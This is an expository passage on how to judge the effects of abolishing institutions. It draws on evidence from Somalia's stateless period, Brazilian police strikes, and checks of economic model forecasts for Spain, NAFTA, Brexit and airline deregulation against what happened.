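Several substitutes took over the functions of the Somali state. Much of the population went back to customary law, the *xeer*, which *Somalia after state collapse* (Powell, Ford and Nowrasteh, 2008) explains in detail. Clan elders judge cases, and the offender compensates the victim instead of going to prison. A killer typically owes 100 camels for a man and 50 for a woman, and a thief returns two animals for each one he stole. If an offender can't pay, his extended family must, so his relatives have a reason to restrain him. They can also disown a persistent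 offender, who then has to find another group to guarantee his payments or leave the clan.

In the towns, businessmen paid for Islamic courts and their guards. Private firms sold water, electricity and transport. Remittance companies brought in an estimated $500 million to $1 billion a year from Somalis abroad. The old banknotes kept circulating without a central bank, and for most of the 1990s they lost value much more slowly than they had under Barre. Telephone service is the clearest example of a gain caused by the collapse itself, which ended a government monopoly and let competitors in. The new companies could install a line in three days, while customers in Kenya waited years.

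Nobody kept reliable crime statistics, so Leeson looked for signs of crime in market prices. Cattle brokers vouch that an animal isn't stolen and are liable if it is. Their fees did not rise between 1988 and 1998, which suggests theft had not become more common. Over roughly the same years, annual cattle sales at the Garissa market, on the Kenyan side of the border, grew from under 25,000 to over 100,000.

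This is good evidence about herders, but the state had done little for them, and they had kept their own law throughout. Farmers along the southern rivers fared worse. Militias fought over their land and seized it, much as Barre's officials had done. Many of these farmers were Bantu, whom other Somalis regarded as inferior. A national average hides the difference between the two groups.

### Comparing Somalia with its neighbours

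Somalia might have improved between 1990 and 2005 under any government, since vaccines and mobile phones were spreading across much of the world. Leeson checked this against Djibouti, Ethiopia and Kenya, and found that Somalia had improved more on most of the indicators he could compare. Powell and colleagues ranked Somalia against 41 other countries in sub-Saharan Africa on 13 measures, seven of which had figures from before the collapse.

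| Somalia's rank (1 is best, out of 36 to 42 countries) | 1985 | 1990 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy | 34 | 37 | 18 |
| Death rate | 30 | 37 | 17 |
| Infant mortality | 31 | 32 | 38 |
| Telephone lines | 33 | 29 | 8 |
| Measles immunisation | 19 | 38 | 42 |
| Immunisation against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough | 21 | 38 | 41 |
| Tuberculosis | – | 40 | 31 |

War might have distorted these rankings, so Powell and colleagues also compared Somalia with the 17 countries that had been at peace since 1980, and with five that had fought wars at about the same time as Somalia. The results were similar. On five of the seven measures, Somalia improved more than the average of the countries that had fought wars. Life expectancy, for instance, rose by 12% in Somalia and by 4% in those countries.

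AIDS also distorts the comparison, because it cut life expectancy sharply in much of southern and eastern Africa during these years. The 17 peaceful countries include Botswana, South Africa, Swaziland and Zambia, while Somalia had far less HIV. Somalia therefore rose from 37th to 18th partly because other countries fell, for a reason unrelated to how they were governed. Its own gain of five years was still unusual, since only three of the 42 countries matched it.

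### Whether the collapse caused the gains

Leeson's figures show a 24% fall in infant mortality, whereas Powell and colleagues found no change between 1990 and 2005. Leeson took his earlier number from a United Nations report and his later one from the CIA's *World Factbook*, so the fall could reflect the change of source rather than a real improvement. Powell and colleagues used the World Bank's series throughout. Another of Leeson's 14 improvements is almost certainly an error. He reports that the share of babies with low birth weight fell from 16% to 0.3%, but rich countries seldom get below about 5%. Both studies include warnings about the data, but counting improved indicators gives unreliable figures the same weight as reliable ones.

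Somalia's starting point was also unusually low. Civil war broke out in the north in 1988, three years before the government fell. *State collapse, informal networks, and the dilemma of state building in Somalia* describes shortages of basic goods that year and says the government had already lost control of most of the population. Life expectancy fell by two years between 1985 and 1990, so two of the five years that Somalia gained afterwards only reversed that decline. Somalia's immunisation rankings fell most steeply while it still had a government.

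Leeson's main conclusion holds up against this objection better than one might expect, because he blames Barre for the war and counts it among the harms of his rule. But this means he has only compared having no government with having a very bad one, so his evidence is of little use for predicting what would happen if a well-governed country such as Denmark abolished its state. He says himself that a limited government might do better than either.

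Changes in money from abroad may explain some of what got worse in Somalia after the state collapsed, and some of what got better. In the mid-1980s foreign aid equaled 58% of national income and paid for nearly all of the country's education. By about 2000 aid had fallen to 9% of national income, and Leeson reasonably attributes the fall in schooling to this loss. But remittances grew enormously after 1991, and they may explain some of the improvements. Leeson replies that Barre had outlawed the earlier system for sending money home, so the collapse itself allowed remittances to grow. That is a fair answer for Somalia, but the money came from people working in countries with functioning governments, and a society without such a diaspora could not count on it.

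Leeson's comparison leaves out the worst period, the year after the collapse, when by his figure civil war and drought killed 300,000 people. If Somalia had 300,000 births a year, and the whole fall in infant mortality he reports was real and due to the collapse, that fall would save about 11,000 lives a year. At that rate, it would take 27 years to save as many people as died in that first year. The drought would have killed some of them under any government. Even so, whether to remove a government depends on the transition as well as on what follows it.

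His comparison also ends before the fighting of 2006, when a transitional government backed by Ethiopia fought an alliance of Islamic courts for the capital. Leeson points out that the three worst disruptions of the stateless period coincided with the three most forceful attempts to set up a government. Somalia's national accounts were poor or missing, so Bonneau, Hall and Zhou used satellite measurements of light at night. They similarly found that the economy stagnated after the transitional government was created in 2004, compared with the stateless years. A forecaster could take these findings as evidence against rebuilding the state, but could just as well count the wars as delayed harm from the collapse, since a country without a government attracts people who want to govern it.

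Somalia may not have been stateless. Somaliland and Puntland, in the north, set up their own administrations, and Leeson's national figures include them. Both raised little tax and left most law to the clans, so Leeson, like Powell and colleagues, treats them as close to stateless. Yet Somaliland spent about 36% of its small budget on security, and 47% of its people had access to sanitation, compared with 26% in Somalia as a whole. Hagmann and Hoehne (2009) criticise the debate about failed states for overlooking the formal and informal systems of government that emerged after 1991. If they are right, Somalia shows what happens when many small authorities replace a central government.

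The economist Dani Rodrik raised a broader objection in an exchange with Leeson about anarchy in general. According to Cato Unbound's *Scaling Up, International Trade, and Demand for Government* (2007), Leeson defended the idea that self-enforcing agreements can work on a large scale. He argued that honest traders can find ways to signal their honesty, and that countries trade heavily without a world government. But those traders, like today's private arbitrators, mostly work under governments that can enforce contracts.

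Somali regions also differed widely in how orderly they became. Reno, in *Somalia And Survival In The Shadow Of The Global Economy*, traces the differences to conditions before the war, including how local elites had dealt with Barre's government and how people had organised the informal economy. A forecaster can therefore look for likely substitutes before an institution goes. Clans could settle murder cases, but some functions, such as borrowing from the World Bank, had no substitute. According to BTI, an index of political and economic change published by the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, Somalia has had an internationally recognised government since 2012, but regained access to international financial institutions only with its debt relief in December 2023.

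### Measuring the effect of a police strike

The psychologist Steven Pinker grew up in Montreal and believed in anarchism as a teenager. His parents told him that all hell would break loose without the police. The city's police went on strike on 7 October 1969. As he recounts in *The Blank Slate* (2002), people robbed six banks and looted about a hundred shops before the army restored order, and he gave up his anarchism. Much of the violence was directed at a limousine company. Taxi drivers, who had long resented its hold on the airport trade, burned down its garage.

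Collections of memorable cases may leave out those in which little changed. A strike by Finnish police in 1976 led to only a small rise in crime. A study of 11 American cities whose police went on strike in the late 1960s and 1970s found no consistent effect on property crime. To go beyond anecdotes, researchers need a counterfactual, which is an estimate of what would have happened if the institution had kept working.

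Strikes do avoid one serious difficulty. Cities with more crime tend to hire more police, so a simple comparison can make police look useless or even harmful. But officers usually strike over pay, and the exact day on which they walk out probably has little to do with how many murders were about to happen. Researchers can therefore compare a place that had a strike with a similar place that didn't, using a method called difference-in-differences:

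effect = (strike area during − strike area before) − (comparison area during − comparison area before)

The second bracket estimates how much would have changed anyway. The estimate is sound only if the two places would have followed parallel paths without the strike. Nobody can observe that directly, but researchers can check whether the paths were parallel beforehand, as Wu and Meyer did for Indiana's counties.

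In February 2020 the Military Police of Ceará, a state in north-eastern Brazil, stopped work for 12 days after rejecting a pay offer. They are the ordinary uniformed police who patrol the streets. *What happens when the police go on strike?* (Aziani, 2022) compared Ceará with Alagoas, another violent north-eastern state, where the police kept working.

| Average homicides per week | Before the strike | During the strike | Increase |
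|---|---|---|---|
| Ceará | 47.8 | 169.0 | 121.2 |
| Alagoas | 22.6 | 36.5 | 13.9 |

The formula gives 121.2 − 13.9 = 107.3 extra homicides a week. But Ceará has nearly three times as many people as Alagoas, so it makes more sense to expect the same percentage rise than the same number of extra deaths. Homicides in Alagoas rose by 62%. The same rise in Ceará would have meant about 77 homicides a week, and the actual number was 119% higher than that. Without the comparison, one would have attributed Ceará's entire 254% rise to the strike. Carnival took place during those weeks, which may be why homicides rose in Alagoas too.

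For his main estimates, Aziani fitted two statistical models to Ceará's weekly homicides from 2015 onwards and used them to forecast homicides for the two weeks of the strike. One model predicted about 68 homicides in the first week and 65 in the second, but the police recorded 201 and 137. Across both models and both weeks, recorded homicides exceeded the forecasts by 110% to 252%.

Aziani's difference-in-differences results imply that homicides increased by 114% to 184%. The lower figures of 76% to 105% come from misreading the coefficients as percentage changes. The regressions use the logarithm of homicides, so the smallest coefficient, 0.761, means that homicides were e^0.761 = 2.14 times as high, an increase of 114%. After this conversion, the results of the two methods agree well. The main weakness is that a single state served as the comparison. Aziani says he would have preferred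 a weighted mix of several states but lacked the data.

### Why the estimates range from 16% to 252%

Other studies of Brazilian strikes give very different numbers. Cardoso and Resende (2018), in *Police and Crime*, used monthly homicide rates in 3,597 municipalities to study 13 strikes between 2010 and 2014, and found an average increase of 16%. Mancha (2022), in *When the State steps down*, used daily deaths by state to study 29 Military Police strikes since 2000, and found an increase of 45%. Guerra (2022), in *Less Policing, More Violence*, separately examined a 2012 strike in Bahia and an earlier one in Ceará.

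| Study | Strikes | Officers missing | Unit of time | Rise in homicides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aziani | Ceará 2020, 12 days | about 50% | week | 110–252% |
| Guerra | Ceará 2011–12, 6 days | 70–90% | day | 147% |
| Guerra | Bahia 2012, 12 days | 30–50% | day | 77% |
| Mancha | 29 strikes, 2000–2019 | varied | day | 45% |
| Cardoso and Resende | 13 strikes of 2–12 days | about 60–80% | month | 16% |

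Averaging over time accounts for much of the gap. If homicides double for five days and stay normal for the other 25, the monthly total rises by only 17%. The strikes Cardoso and Resende studied lasted a little over four days on average. If all of the 16% increase they found occurred on strike days, homicides on those days roughly doubled, which brings their result much closer to Aziani's.

Mancha thinks his figure is higher than Cardoso and Resende's because he used daily data. That probably explains part of the gap, but the same adjustment would put their figure well above his 45%, so something else must differ too. Cardoso and Resende included strikes that were large and disruptive enough to make the news, or that had needed federal help. Mancha took his strikes from a labour research institute's records, which would also include quiet ones. Choosing strikes partly by how much trouble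 they caused tends to make strikes look more dangerous.

Averaging over an area has a similar effect. If killings triple in neighbourhoods that normally account for a third of a state's homicides and don't change elsewhere, the state's total rises by 67%. In Brazil about 30% of murders happen in 20 municipalities, so a study's result depends heavily on whether it gives most weight to those places or to thousands of quiet towns.

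The share of officers who stayed away also matters. More than twice as many were missing in Ceará in 2011–12 as in Bahia, and the rise in murders was about twice as large. Guerra divided the percentage rise in murders by the largest reported percentage fall in policing to estimate an elasticity, the percentage change in murders for each 1% change in policing. The results were −1.63 for Ceará and −1.54 for Bahia. The similarity is encouraging, but the staffing figures came from newspapers, and strikers have a reason to exaggerate their numbers. In Ceará, car robberies also increased by 533%, while thefts of unattended cars hardly changed.

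The effects of a police strike vary by place, depending on who is ready to exploit the absence of police. Mancha examined the 2020 strike in Fortaleza, Ceará's capital, where two drug gangs had been fighting over territory since 2016. He looked up the homicide victims' names in court records and found that, in the districts the gangs disputed, victims who were suspected gang members accounted for about 70% of the increase in homicides.

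He explains this with a simple model. A gang that keeps the peace earns Q from its present share of the drug trade. If it attacks, it has a probability p of winning the whole trade, worth V, and it loses L in the fighting. With probability c the police intervene, which costs it a further K. It attacks when

pV − L − cK > Q

Suppose a gang earns 30 from a trade worth 100 and has an even chance of winning all of it by attacking its rival. It loses L = 10 by fighting and a further K = 40 if the police intervene. If the chance of intervention is one in two, attacking is worth 50 − 10 − 20 = 20, so the gang keeps the peace. If a police strike cuts that chance to one in ten, attacking is worth 50 − 10 − 4 = 36, so the gang attacks. Its rival can make the same calculation, which makes waiting dangerous, much as Hobbes argued about farmers.

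Mancha also found that killings rose less during an earlier Ceará strike, when a single gang dominated. Guerra's figures partly fit this. His estimate for the 2011–12 strike is about as high as those for 2020, but far more officers were absent, so the rise per absent officer was smaller. In a city without armed rivals, a strike might lead to little more than shoplifting and speeding.

### Why small changes in police numbers seem to do so little

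These results appear to clash with a large body of American research. *Conclusions from the history of research into the effects of police force size on crime* (Lee, Eck and Corsaro, 2016) combined 229 findings from 62 studies. The average effect was −0.030, meaning that when police numbers rise by one standard deviation (a measure of how much they usually vary), crime falls by about 3% of its own standard deviation. The 95% confidence interval, from −0.078 to 0.019, includes zero, so the effect could easily be due to chance.

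Crime surged in Liverpool and Boston when the police went on strike in 1919, and in Denmark when the German occupiers arrested the police in 1944. Lee and colleagues cite these cases and don't conclude that a city could do without police. They explain the contrast with the studies by diminishing returns, as with the caseworkers in the housing-benefit office. American cities already have many officers, so the studies measured changes at a level where each additional officer has little effect on crime. A strike moves a city back towards the level where each officer has a larger effect.

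The two sets of results could both be true even without diminishing returns of that kind. Between 1990 and 2010, the number of officers per person in large American cities typically varied by only 2% or 3% around its average. Suppose homicides are inversely proportional to the number of officers at work, which would be a strong effect.

| Officers at work | Homicides a year |
|---|---|
| 100% | 100 |
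| 97% | 103 |
| 90% | 111 |
| 50% | 200 |
| 25% | 400 |

Halving the force doubles the number of homicides, roughly as in Ceará. But a city with 100 homicides a year that loses 3% of its officers sees only three more, and chance alone commonly moves the total up or down by about ten. This could explain why decades of research on such small changes produced more or less contradictory results. The meta-analysis shows that the effect of small changes is hard to detect and probably modest, which does not support the conclusion that hiring more police "does nothing to reduce crime." Other studies have found an effect, and Guerra lists murder elasticities from four of them that range from −0.11 to −0.91.

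The formula behind the table also shows why a curve should not be extended from police strikes to abolition. It predicts infinitely many homicides when there are no officers. Any curve that fits the observed range will give some prediction for zero officers, but that prediction depends on which curve was chosen.

### Sudden and planned removal

A police strike is a poor model of planned police abolition, mainly because no one has time to adapt. In Ceará the authorities sent soldiers and told people to be careful, and Aziani stresses that nobody had prepared a strategy to limit the damage. A city that gave two years' notice could train mediators, pay for night watchmen and redesign its emergency line. Some of these substitutes might fail, but researchers can't learn which ones by studying a strike.

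Because strikes are short, people planning a murder may also rush to commit it before the police return. If strikes only brought murders forward, there should be fewer than usual afterwards. In Ceará the number fell back at once to about the normal level but did not drop below it in the following month, so most of the extra murders seem to have been ones that would not otherwise have happened.

Other features of a strike make it milder than abolition. Detectives in Brazil belong to a separate force, and Mancha found no clear rise in homicides when that force went on strike. During a patrol strike, detectives can still investigate, courts still sit, and a killer knows that the police will probably look for him once the dispute is over. Permanent abolition would remove that threat too, unless something replaced the police. Gangs would also have time to recruit, buy weapons and take over districts.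 A strike's death toll therefore sets neither an upper nor a lower limit on the deaths to expect from abolition.

Police strikes provide evidence about the first two weeks at most, while the Somali comparisons begin about nine years after the state collapsed. Neither covers the months in which substitutes become established or fail. Denmark was without its regular police for more than seven months, but it was under foreign occupation at the time, so it is doubtful that its experience applies to peacetime.

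Evidence on deliberate, lasting cuts is scarcer. Mancha describes the case of Newark, New Jersey, which laid off 13% of its police officers in November 2010. Piza and Chillar (2021) compared Newark with neighbouring Jersey City, which made no such layoffs, and found that recorded offences rose significantly in Newark. This suggests that lasting cuts can do harm as well as sudden removals. But Newark laid off the officers to save money, so the case is weak evidence about what would happen if a city spent the savings on something meant to replace them.

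## Economic forecasts of institutional change compared with what happened

When a government plans to change its trade, tax or welfare rules, economists often publish numerical predictions that can be compared with the results years later. Police strikes and state collapses seldom have such forecasts. The best-recorded cases are changes to large bodies of rules, such as Britain's departure from the European Union (Brexit). Two other cases are the abolition of an American airline regulator and of an American welfare programme.

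### How a model gets from the old rules to the new ones

To forecast the effects of a rule change, an economist usually builds a simplified computer model of the economy and adjusts it until it reproduces the real figures for some year under the old rules. She then changes the rule in the model, for example by setting a tariff (a tax on imports) to zero, and solves for the new equilibrium, the prices at which supply matches demand in every market. In *A Primer on Static AGE Models*, Kehoe and Kehoe describe this procedure for applied general equilibrium models, which cover a whole economy. Firms in such a model buy from each other, so a tariff on steel also raises the price of cars.

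The results depend heavily on how readily buyers switch between suppliers. Most trade models treat German and Japanese cars as different goods that can partly replace each other, and represent how easily buyers swap them with a number called the elasticity, σ. If a 10% tariff is removed and the price of imports falls to match, purchases of imports relative to home-made goods are multiplied by 1.1^σ, a rise of 33% if σ is 3 and 114% if σ is 8. Economists have to estimate σ from how buyers behaved under the old rules.

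The economist Robert Lucas explained in 1976 why this can go wrong. Write behaviour as

y = f(x, θ)

where y is what people do, x is the circumstances they face, and θ stands for the numbers that describe how they respond. A forecaster estimates θ under the old rules, changes x, and works out the new y. But people respond as they do partly because of the rules they live under, so θ is itself a function of the policy regime r. If the regime changes to r′, the right forecast is f(x′, θ(r′)), and the forecaster who uses her old estimate has calculated f(x′, θ(r)) instead. Economists call this the Lucas critique.

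The landlords in the town with the housing-benefit office show how large the mistake can be. Suppose they evict 5% of the tenants who fall £1,000 behind, and that closing the office would raise the number of such tenants from 200 to 600. Holding the 5% fixed, the council forecasts 30 evictions, up from 10. But the landlords are patient because they expect the office to pay in the end. Let π be the chance that a landlord eventually gets his £1,000. Waiting loses him (1 − π) × £1,000 on average, and he evicts if evicting would cost him less than that. The cost of evicting varies evenly between £0 and £2,000 from one landlord to the next, so the share who evict is

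θ = (1 − π) × 1,000/2,000 = (1 − π)/2

While the office is open, π is 0.9 and θ, the share of tenants in arrears who are evicted, is 5%, as the council found. If closing the office cuts π to 0.2, θ rises to 40%. Of 600 tenants in arrears, 240 would then be evicted, eight times the forecast of 30.

Lucas wanted economists to build their models from things that a policy change doesn't affect, in this case the cost of evicting. General equilibrium models follow this advice up to a point, since they start from people's tastes and firms' technology. But even such inputs may change. If hundreds of landlords went to court in the same month, the wait would grow and evicting would cost more.

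The critique matters less for small changes. If the office became slightly less reliable and π fell from 0.90 to 0.88, θ would rise only from 5% to 6%, and the old estimate would still be nearly right. The critique is therefore another reason not to predict the effect of closing an institution from the effect of cutting it back slightly. People can also adapt to a rule that software applies, which changes θ in the same way.

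### Spain joins the European Community

Timothy Kehoe, an economist who has built many of these models, has also spent decades checking them. In Kehoe (2016), *Applied General Equilibrium Modeling in Spain and Mexico*, he recalls a team that modelled Spain's 1986 entry into the European Community, the forerunner of the EU. Entry required Spain to replace its indirect taxes with a value-added tax, and it made much smaller changes to some trade barriers.

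Officials at the economy ministry, which supported the research, had said publicly that the new tax would raise no extra money. The model predicted that it would increase indirect tax revenue by 3.3% of GDP. The ministry used a clause in its contract to stop the team from publishing this forecast in Castilian Spanish around the time of the reform, so they published it in Catalan. Indirect tax revenue then rose by 2.4% of GDP. Two members of the team later traced much of the shortfall to tax evasion.

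Across five kinds of government revenue, the correlation between the predicted and actual changes was 0.99, where 1 is a perfect match in pattern and 0 means no relation. This figure exaggerates the forecast's accuracy because one item, indirect taxes, was much larger than the rest. A forecast that got indirect taxes right and predicted no change in the others would have scored 0.96. The forecast was useful because it correctly contradicted the ministry about indirect taxes.

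The model was much less accurate for consumer prices until the team added two events to it that nobody had forecast. In 1986 the price of oil halved, and a drought damaged Spanish farming.

| What the model included | Correlation with actual price changes |
|---|---|
| The reform only | −0.08 |
| Oil and drought only | 0.87 |
| The reform, oil and drought | 0.94 |

Kehoe, Polo and Sancho (1995), in *An Evaluation of the Performance of an Applied General Equilibrium Model*, concluded that the model performed well, particularly with these shocks included. Kehoe concedes that the output is then no longer a prediction. The middle row suggests that most of the match in prices came from the oil shock and the drought, and that the reform added little. Still, the exercise separates errors in the model's equations from errors caused by events the forecast left out. The equations handled the oil shock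 well once the modelers added it, so the original price forecast failed mainly because other things changed at the same time as the reform.

### Free trade in North America

The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), which took effect in 1994, removed most tariffs between the United States, Canada and Mexico. Economists had used general equilibrium models to advise all three governments. Kehoe (2003), in *An Evaluation of the Performance of Applied General Equilibrium Models*, tested three of the most prominent, built by Brown, Deardorff and Stern, by Cox and Harris, and by Sobarzo. He found that the models "drastically underestimated" the effect on trade and missed much of the pattern across industries.

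Kehoe's figures for Mexico's imports from its two partners, in *The Challenges of Predicting the Impact of Trade Reforms*, show how far off the forecasts were.

| Mexican imports from the US and Canada, relative to Mexico's GDP | Sobarzo's prediction | Actual change, 1989–2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | −2.7% | 218.5% |
| Rubber | −0.1% | 178.2% |
| Food | −5.0% | 128.8% |
| Non-electrical machinery | 20.7% | 115.8% |
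| Metal products | 9.5% | 94.8% |
| Wood | 11.7% | 2.9% |
| Petroleum | −6.8% | −71.2% |

Sobarzo's model predicted that none of 21 industries would grow by more than 21%, but 17 grew by more than 50%. The correlation between prediction and outcome was −0.12, so the model did not help identify the industries that would grow most. For the model by Brown, Deardorff and Stern, the correlation was 0.39 for American exports to Canada and −0.28 for Canadian exports to the United States. For the papers at a 1992 conference on the agreement, Kehoe put the average correlation at about zero.

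This is a harsh test because the models estimated only what the agreement would do, while the actual figures cover twenty years that included a Mexican currency crisis and the rise of China as an exporter. Measuring trade relative to GDP removes only some of the effects of those events. But adding outside shocks, which had corrected the price forecast for Spain, did not work here. In a 2000 doctoral thesis, Alan Fox looked for shocks that would improve the results of Brown, Deardorff and Stern's model and found none.

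Kehoe blames the way the models treated goods that countries hardly traded. In these models, a tariff cut multiplies existing trade, so an industry with large exports gains a lot, one with tiny exports gains very little, and one with no exports gains nothing. Actual trade grew fastest in the goods that had been traded least. Before the agreement, Canada exported 1,855 kinds of product to Mexico, and 1,326 of them together made up only a tenth of the total. After a trade agreement, exports of hundreds of such products typically start growing quickly at the same time.

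Kehoe therefore tried a much cruder rule, which predicts that an industry grows more if little-traded products make up more of its trade. For Mexico's imports, its predictions had a correlation of 0.47 with what happened. The rule has no theory behind it, which Lucas had warned against and Kehoe regards as its main weakness. It still predicted better than a model built on tastes and technology, because it used a pattern that had appeared after earlier changes of the same kind.

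### Later trade models

Kehoe, Pujolas and Rossbach (2016), in *Quantitative Trade Models*, checked whether newer models had fixed the problem. They ran GTAP, a model widely used by trade officials, on later US agreements with Australia and Chile and later Chinese agreements with Chile and New Zealand. Across the eight resulting export flows, the correlation between GTAP's predictions and the outcomes averaged zero. The crude rule's correlation averaged 0.49, and the rule did better than GTAP in all eight cases.

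They also tested a model of NAFTA by Lorenzo Caliendo and Fernando Parro, which draws on newer trade theory. It scored 0.54 for American exports to Mexico but −0.68 for Mexican exports to Canada, and its average was again about zero. Leaving out the links between industries hardly changed its accuracy, though those links are one of the main reasons for building such a complicated model.

Fox, Shikher and Tsigas (2015), in *Predicting the effects of NAFTA with the BDS, GTAP, and EK models*, reached a much more favourable result. They used a model in which some firms in an industry are more productive than others, with data mostly from before the agreement. It predicted that trade among the three countries would grow by 25.9% as a share of their total trade, and it grew by 26.1%. Across industries, the correlation between predictions and outcomes was between 0.72 and 0.98, except for trade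 between Canada and Mexico. The GTAP model also predicted well.

The two teams' results differ partly because they measured different things. Fox and colleagues worked with broader industries and with each partner's share of a country's imports. They also modelled the removal of barriers other than tariffs, such as quotas, using figures from 1999 to 2001 because no earlier ones existed. The choice of elasticity also affected the results. GTAP did best with every elasticity set to 8 and badly underestimated the growth in trade with every elasticity set to 3, but someone in 1992 would have had to know that 8 was the better choice. The results, which Fox and colleagues labelled preliminary, show that a model with the right structure could have come close to what happened, but they are weaker evidence that anyone would have chosen that model at the time.

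Forecasts of NAFTA's overall benefits look more accurate than the forecasts by industry. Kehoe and Kehoe's *Capturing NAFTA's Impact With Applied General Equilibrium Models* reported that four teams expected gains worth 2% to 5% of GDP for Mexico, about 0.1% for the United States and none for Canada. Caliendo and Parro's *Estimates of the Trade and Welfare Effects of NAFTA* (2012) later put the effects of the tariff cuts at 1.31% for Mexico, 0.08% for the United States and −0.06% for Canada. The order and rough scale match, although Mexico's gain falls below the forecast range. The economists Burfisher, Robinson and Thierfelder called the mainstream forecasts "basically correct" in a 2001 passage reproduced in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*.

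But Caliendo and Parro's figures also come from a model, whose predictions by industry were on average no better than chance. Nobody can observe a welfare gain directly, so two models may agree because they share an assumption. Economic growth can be checked against a forecast. Kehoe's team had told the Mexican government to expect substantially faster growth, but growth did not increase significantly.

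### Britain leaves the European Union

Before the British referendum of June 2016, the International Monetary Fund collected forecasts of the economic effects of leaving the EU. The average forecast was a long-run loss of about 4% of GDP. In April, the Treasury, Britain's finance ministry, estimated that GDP would be 6.2% lower after 15 years if Britain left with a negotiated trade agreement. In May it forecast that a vote to leave would cause a year-long recession, and that after two years GDP would be 3.6% lower than it would otherwise have been, or 6% lower in a more severe case.

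The recession that the Treasury had forecast didn't come. The economy kept growing and unemployment fell. The Treasury had assumed that the government would start the formal process of leaving the EU at once, but the government waited until March 2017. The Treasury had also made no allowance for help from the Bank of England, which cut interest rates.

However, an economy can fall behind without shrinking, and a shortfall is much harder to see than a recession. *The Economic Impact of Brexit* (Bloom, Bunn and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the vote had reduced output by between 1.7% and 2.5% by 2018. That is roughly half to two-thirds of the Treasury's milder figure, so the Treasury, though badly wrong about a recession, was less wrong about the loss.

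Judging the long-run forecasts requires an estimate of how Britain would have grown inside the EU. Bloom and colleagues estimate this in two ways. The first compares the growth of British GDP per head since the referendum with that of 33 other countries, mostly European. They use five averages of these countries because none is obviously right. One counts every country equally. Three others give more weight to large economies, to large economies nearby, and to countries that trade a lot with Britain, respectively. The last is a synthetic control, in which an algorithm chooses the mix of countries that best matches Britain before the vote. By early 2025 Britain had fallen behind by 6% to 10%, depending on the average, with a mean of 8%.

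Their other estimate uses difference-in-differences, as Aziani did for the police strike in Ceará, but compares British firms instead of states. A firm that sold to the EU, bought from it or employed its citizens had more to lose than one that did none of these. For each of about 7,000 firms, they averaged six such measures into an exposure score E between 0 and 1, and fitted

Yᵢₜ = β × Eᵢ × Postₜ + fᵢ + mₜ + eᵢₜ

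Here Y is the growth of firm i's investment, employment or productivity in year t, and Post is 1 after the referendum and 0 before it. The term f allows for each firm's usual growth, m for whatever affected all firms in that year, and e for chance. The coefficient β measures how much worse exposed firms did after the vote than their own past would suggest. Investment at a firm with the average exposure of 0.1 grew by 1.7 percentage points a year less, or about 12% over seven years. Combining the effects on investment, employment and productivity gives a loss of 6% of GDP.

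The two methods have different weaknesses, so it helps to use both. Researchers who compare countries can mistake the effects of Covid or government spending for those of Brexit. Comparing firms largely avoids this problem, and Bloom and colleagues also allowed for how hard Covid had hit each firm. But the term m absorbs any effect that Brexit had on all firms alike, such as making customers nervous. The 6% therefore leaves out any harm to firms with no European business, and any benefit to them from lower interest rates.

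### Whether the Brexit forecasts were right

Bloom and colleagues estimate that the loss was 4% to 6% in 2021 and 6% to 8% by 2025. They conclude that the forecasts were accurate over five years and too low over ten. This is slightly generous, because the economists of 2016 were forecasting the long run. If a loss they expected to build up over many years reached 4% in five and kept growing, they underestimated both its speed and its size. The Treasury's May forecast, by contrast, overestimated the early damage.

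The 4% forecast was also right partly for the wrong reason. Most of the forecasters reasoned from trade barriers, but Britain stayed in the single market and customs union until the end of 2020. The largest effects on productivity within firms came between 2018 and 2020, before the new barriers existed. Investment was lower mainly because of uncertainty, and many senior managers spent hours each week preparing for rules that nobody had written yet. Bloom and colleagues think the original forecasts may have been too low because they left out the effects of this uncertainty. Anyone forecasting the effects of abolishing an institution could make the same mistake by comparing only the periods before and after and ignoring the years of argument in between.

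The economist Julian Jessop, in *What the NBER gets wrong on the 'Economic Impact of Brexit'*, thinks the estimated loss is far too large. He points out that the British economy has grown by about 12% since 2016, more than those of Germany, France, Italy and Japan. Another 8% would have made Britain the fastest-growing G7 economy apart from the United States, which he finds unlikely. He also objects to the synthetic control used for comparison, which is 61% United States, 11% Estonia and 9.5% Greece, and gives no weight to France or Germany. The United States had cheap energy, large government deficits and an AI boom. British GDP per head did about as well as that of France and Germany.

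The first point is weaker than it looks, since much of the 12% reflects a growing population. GDP per head rose by only about 4%. The objection to using the United States as a comparison is stronger, but the average that favours large economies nearby, and so gives heavy weight to Germany and France, still produces a gap of 6%. Those countries are imperfect comparisons too, because Brexit also made it harder for them to trade with Britain, and Germany depended heavily on Russian gas. The estimate from firms doesn't use comparisons with other countries.

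Jessop is more persuasive on employment. Bloom and colleagues estimate that Brexit reduced it by 3% to 4%, but unemployment has averaged little more than 4% since 2016, so he asks where the extra workers would have come from. *Brexit as a Forecasting Laboratory* (Leiser, 2026) summarises a Centre for European Reform study, which found that by 2024 Britain had slightly more foreign workers than it would have had inside the EU. If that is right, nearly all the extra workers would have to be people already living in Britain.

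Jessop also disputes the damage to trade. Britain's official budget forecaster had assumed that exports and imports would both be 15% lower, but he thinks the figures support a loss of a few per cent at most, because trade in services grew well. That would weaken one explanation for a large economic loss, but Bloom and colleagues attribute much of the damage to uncertainty and wasted effort.

Some loss seems well supported, and the evidence for the 6% figure is firmer than for the 8% figure. If Jessop is right that the true figure is much lower, the 2016 forecasters may have been accurate or even too pessimistic. Judging such a forecast depends on the counterfactual, which nobody can observe even ten years later.

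The Centre for European Reform's total also hides a change in where workers came from. Britain had 785,000 fewer workers from the EU and 992,000 more from elsewhere than the Centre estimates it would have had as a member. Campaigners for leaving had led many voters to expect less immigration overall. Leiser argues that the swap was foreseeable because hospitals, farms and care homes would still need staff. That is easier to say in 2026, and the numbers also depended on visa rules that later governments chose. His case against the ministers who promised a quick trade deal is stronger, because the deal took four and a half years and the EU had an obvious interest in not making departure look attractive to its other members.

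### Abolishing an airline regulator and a welfare programme

For four decades the US Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly between American states, on which routes and at what fares. Congress voted in 1978 to phase out these powers, and the board closed at the end of 1984. But another agency continued to regulate safety, and the Department of Transportation took over the subsidies for flights to small towns.

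The economist Clifford Winston compared the predictions with the results in *Economic Deregulation: Days of Reckoning for Microeconomists* (1993). He found that economists had generally been right to predict large benefits, chiefly from lower fares. He estimated that passengers and airlines together gained about $14 billion to $20 billion a year in 1990 dollars. Like the Brexit estimates, this figure depends on a model of what would have happened otherwise, in this case the fares the board would have allowed.

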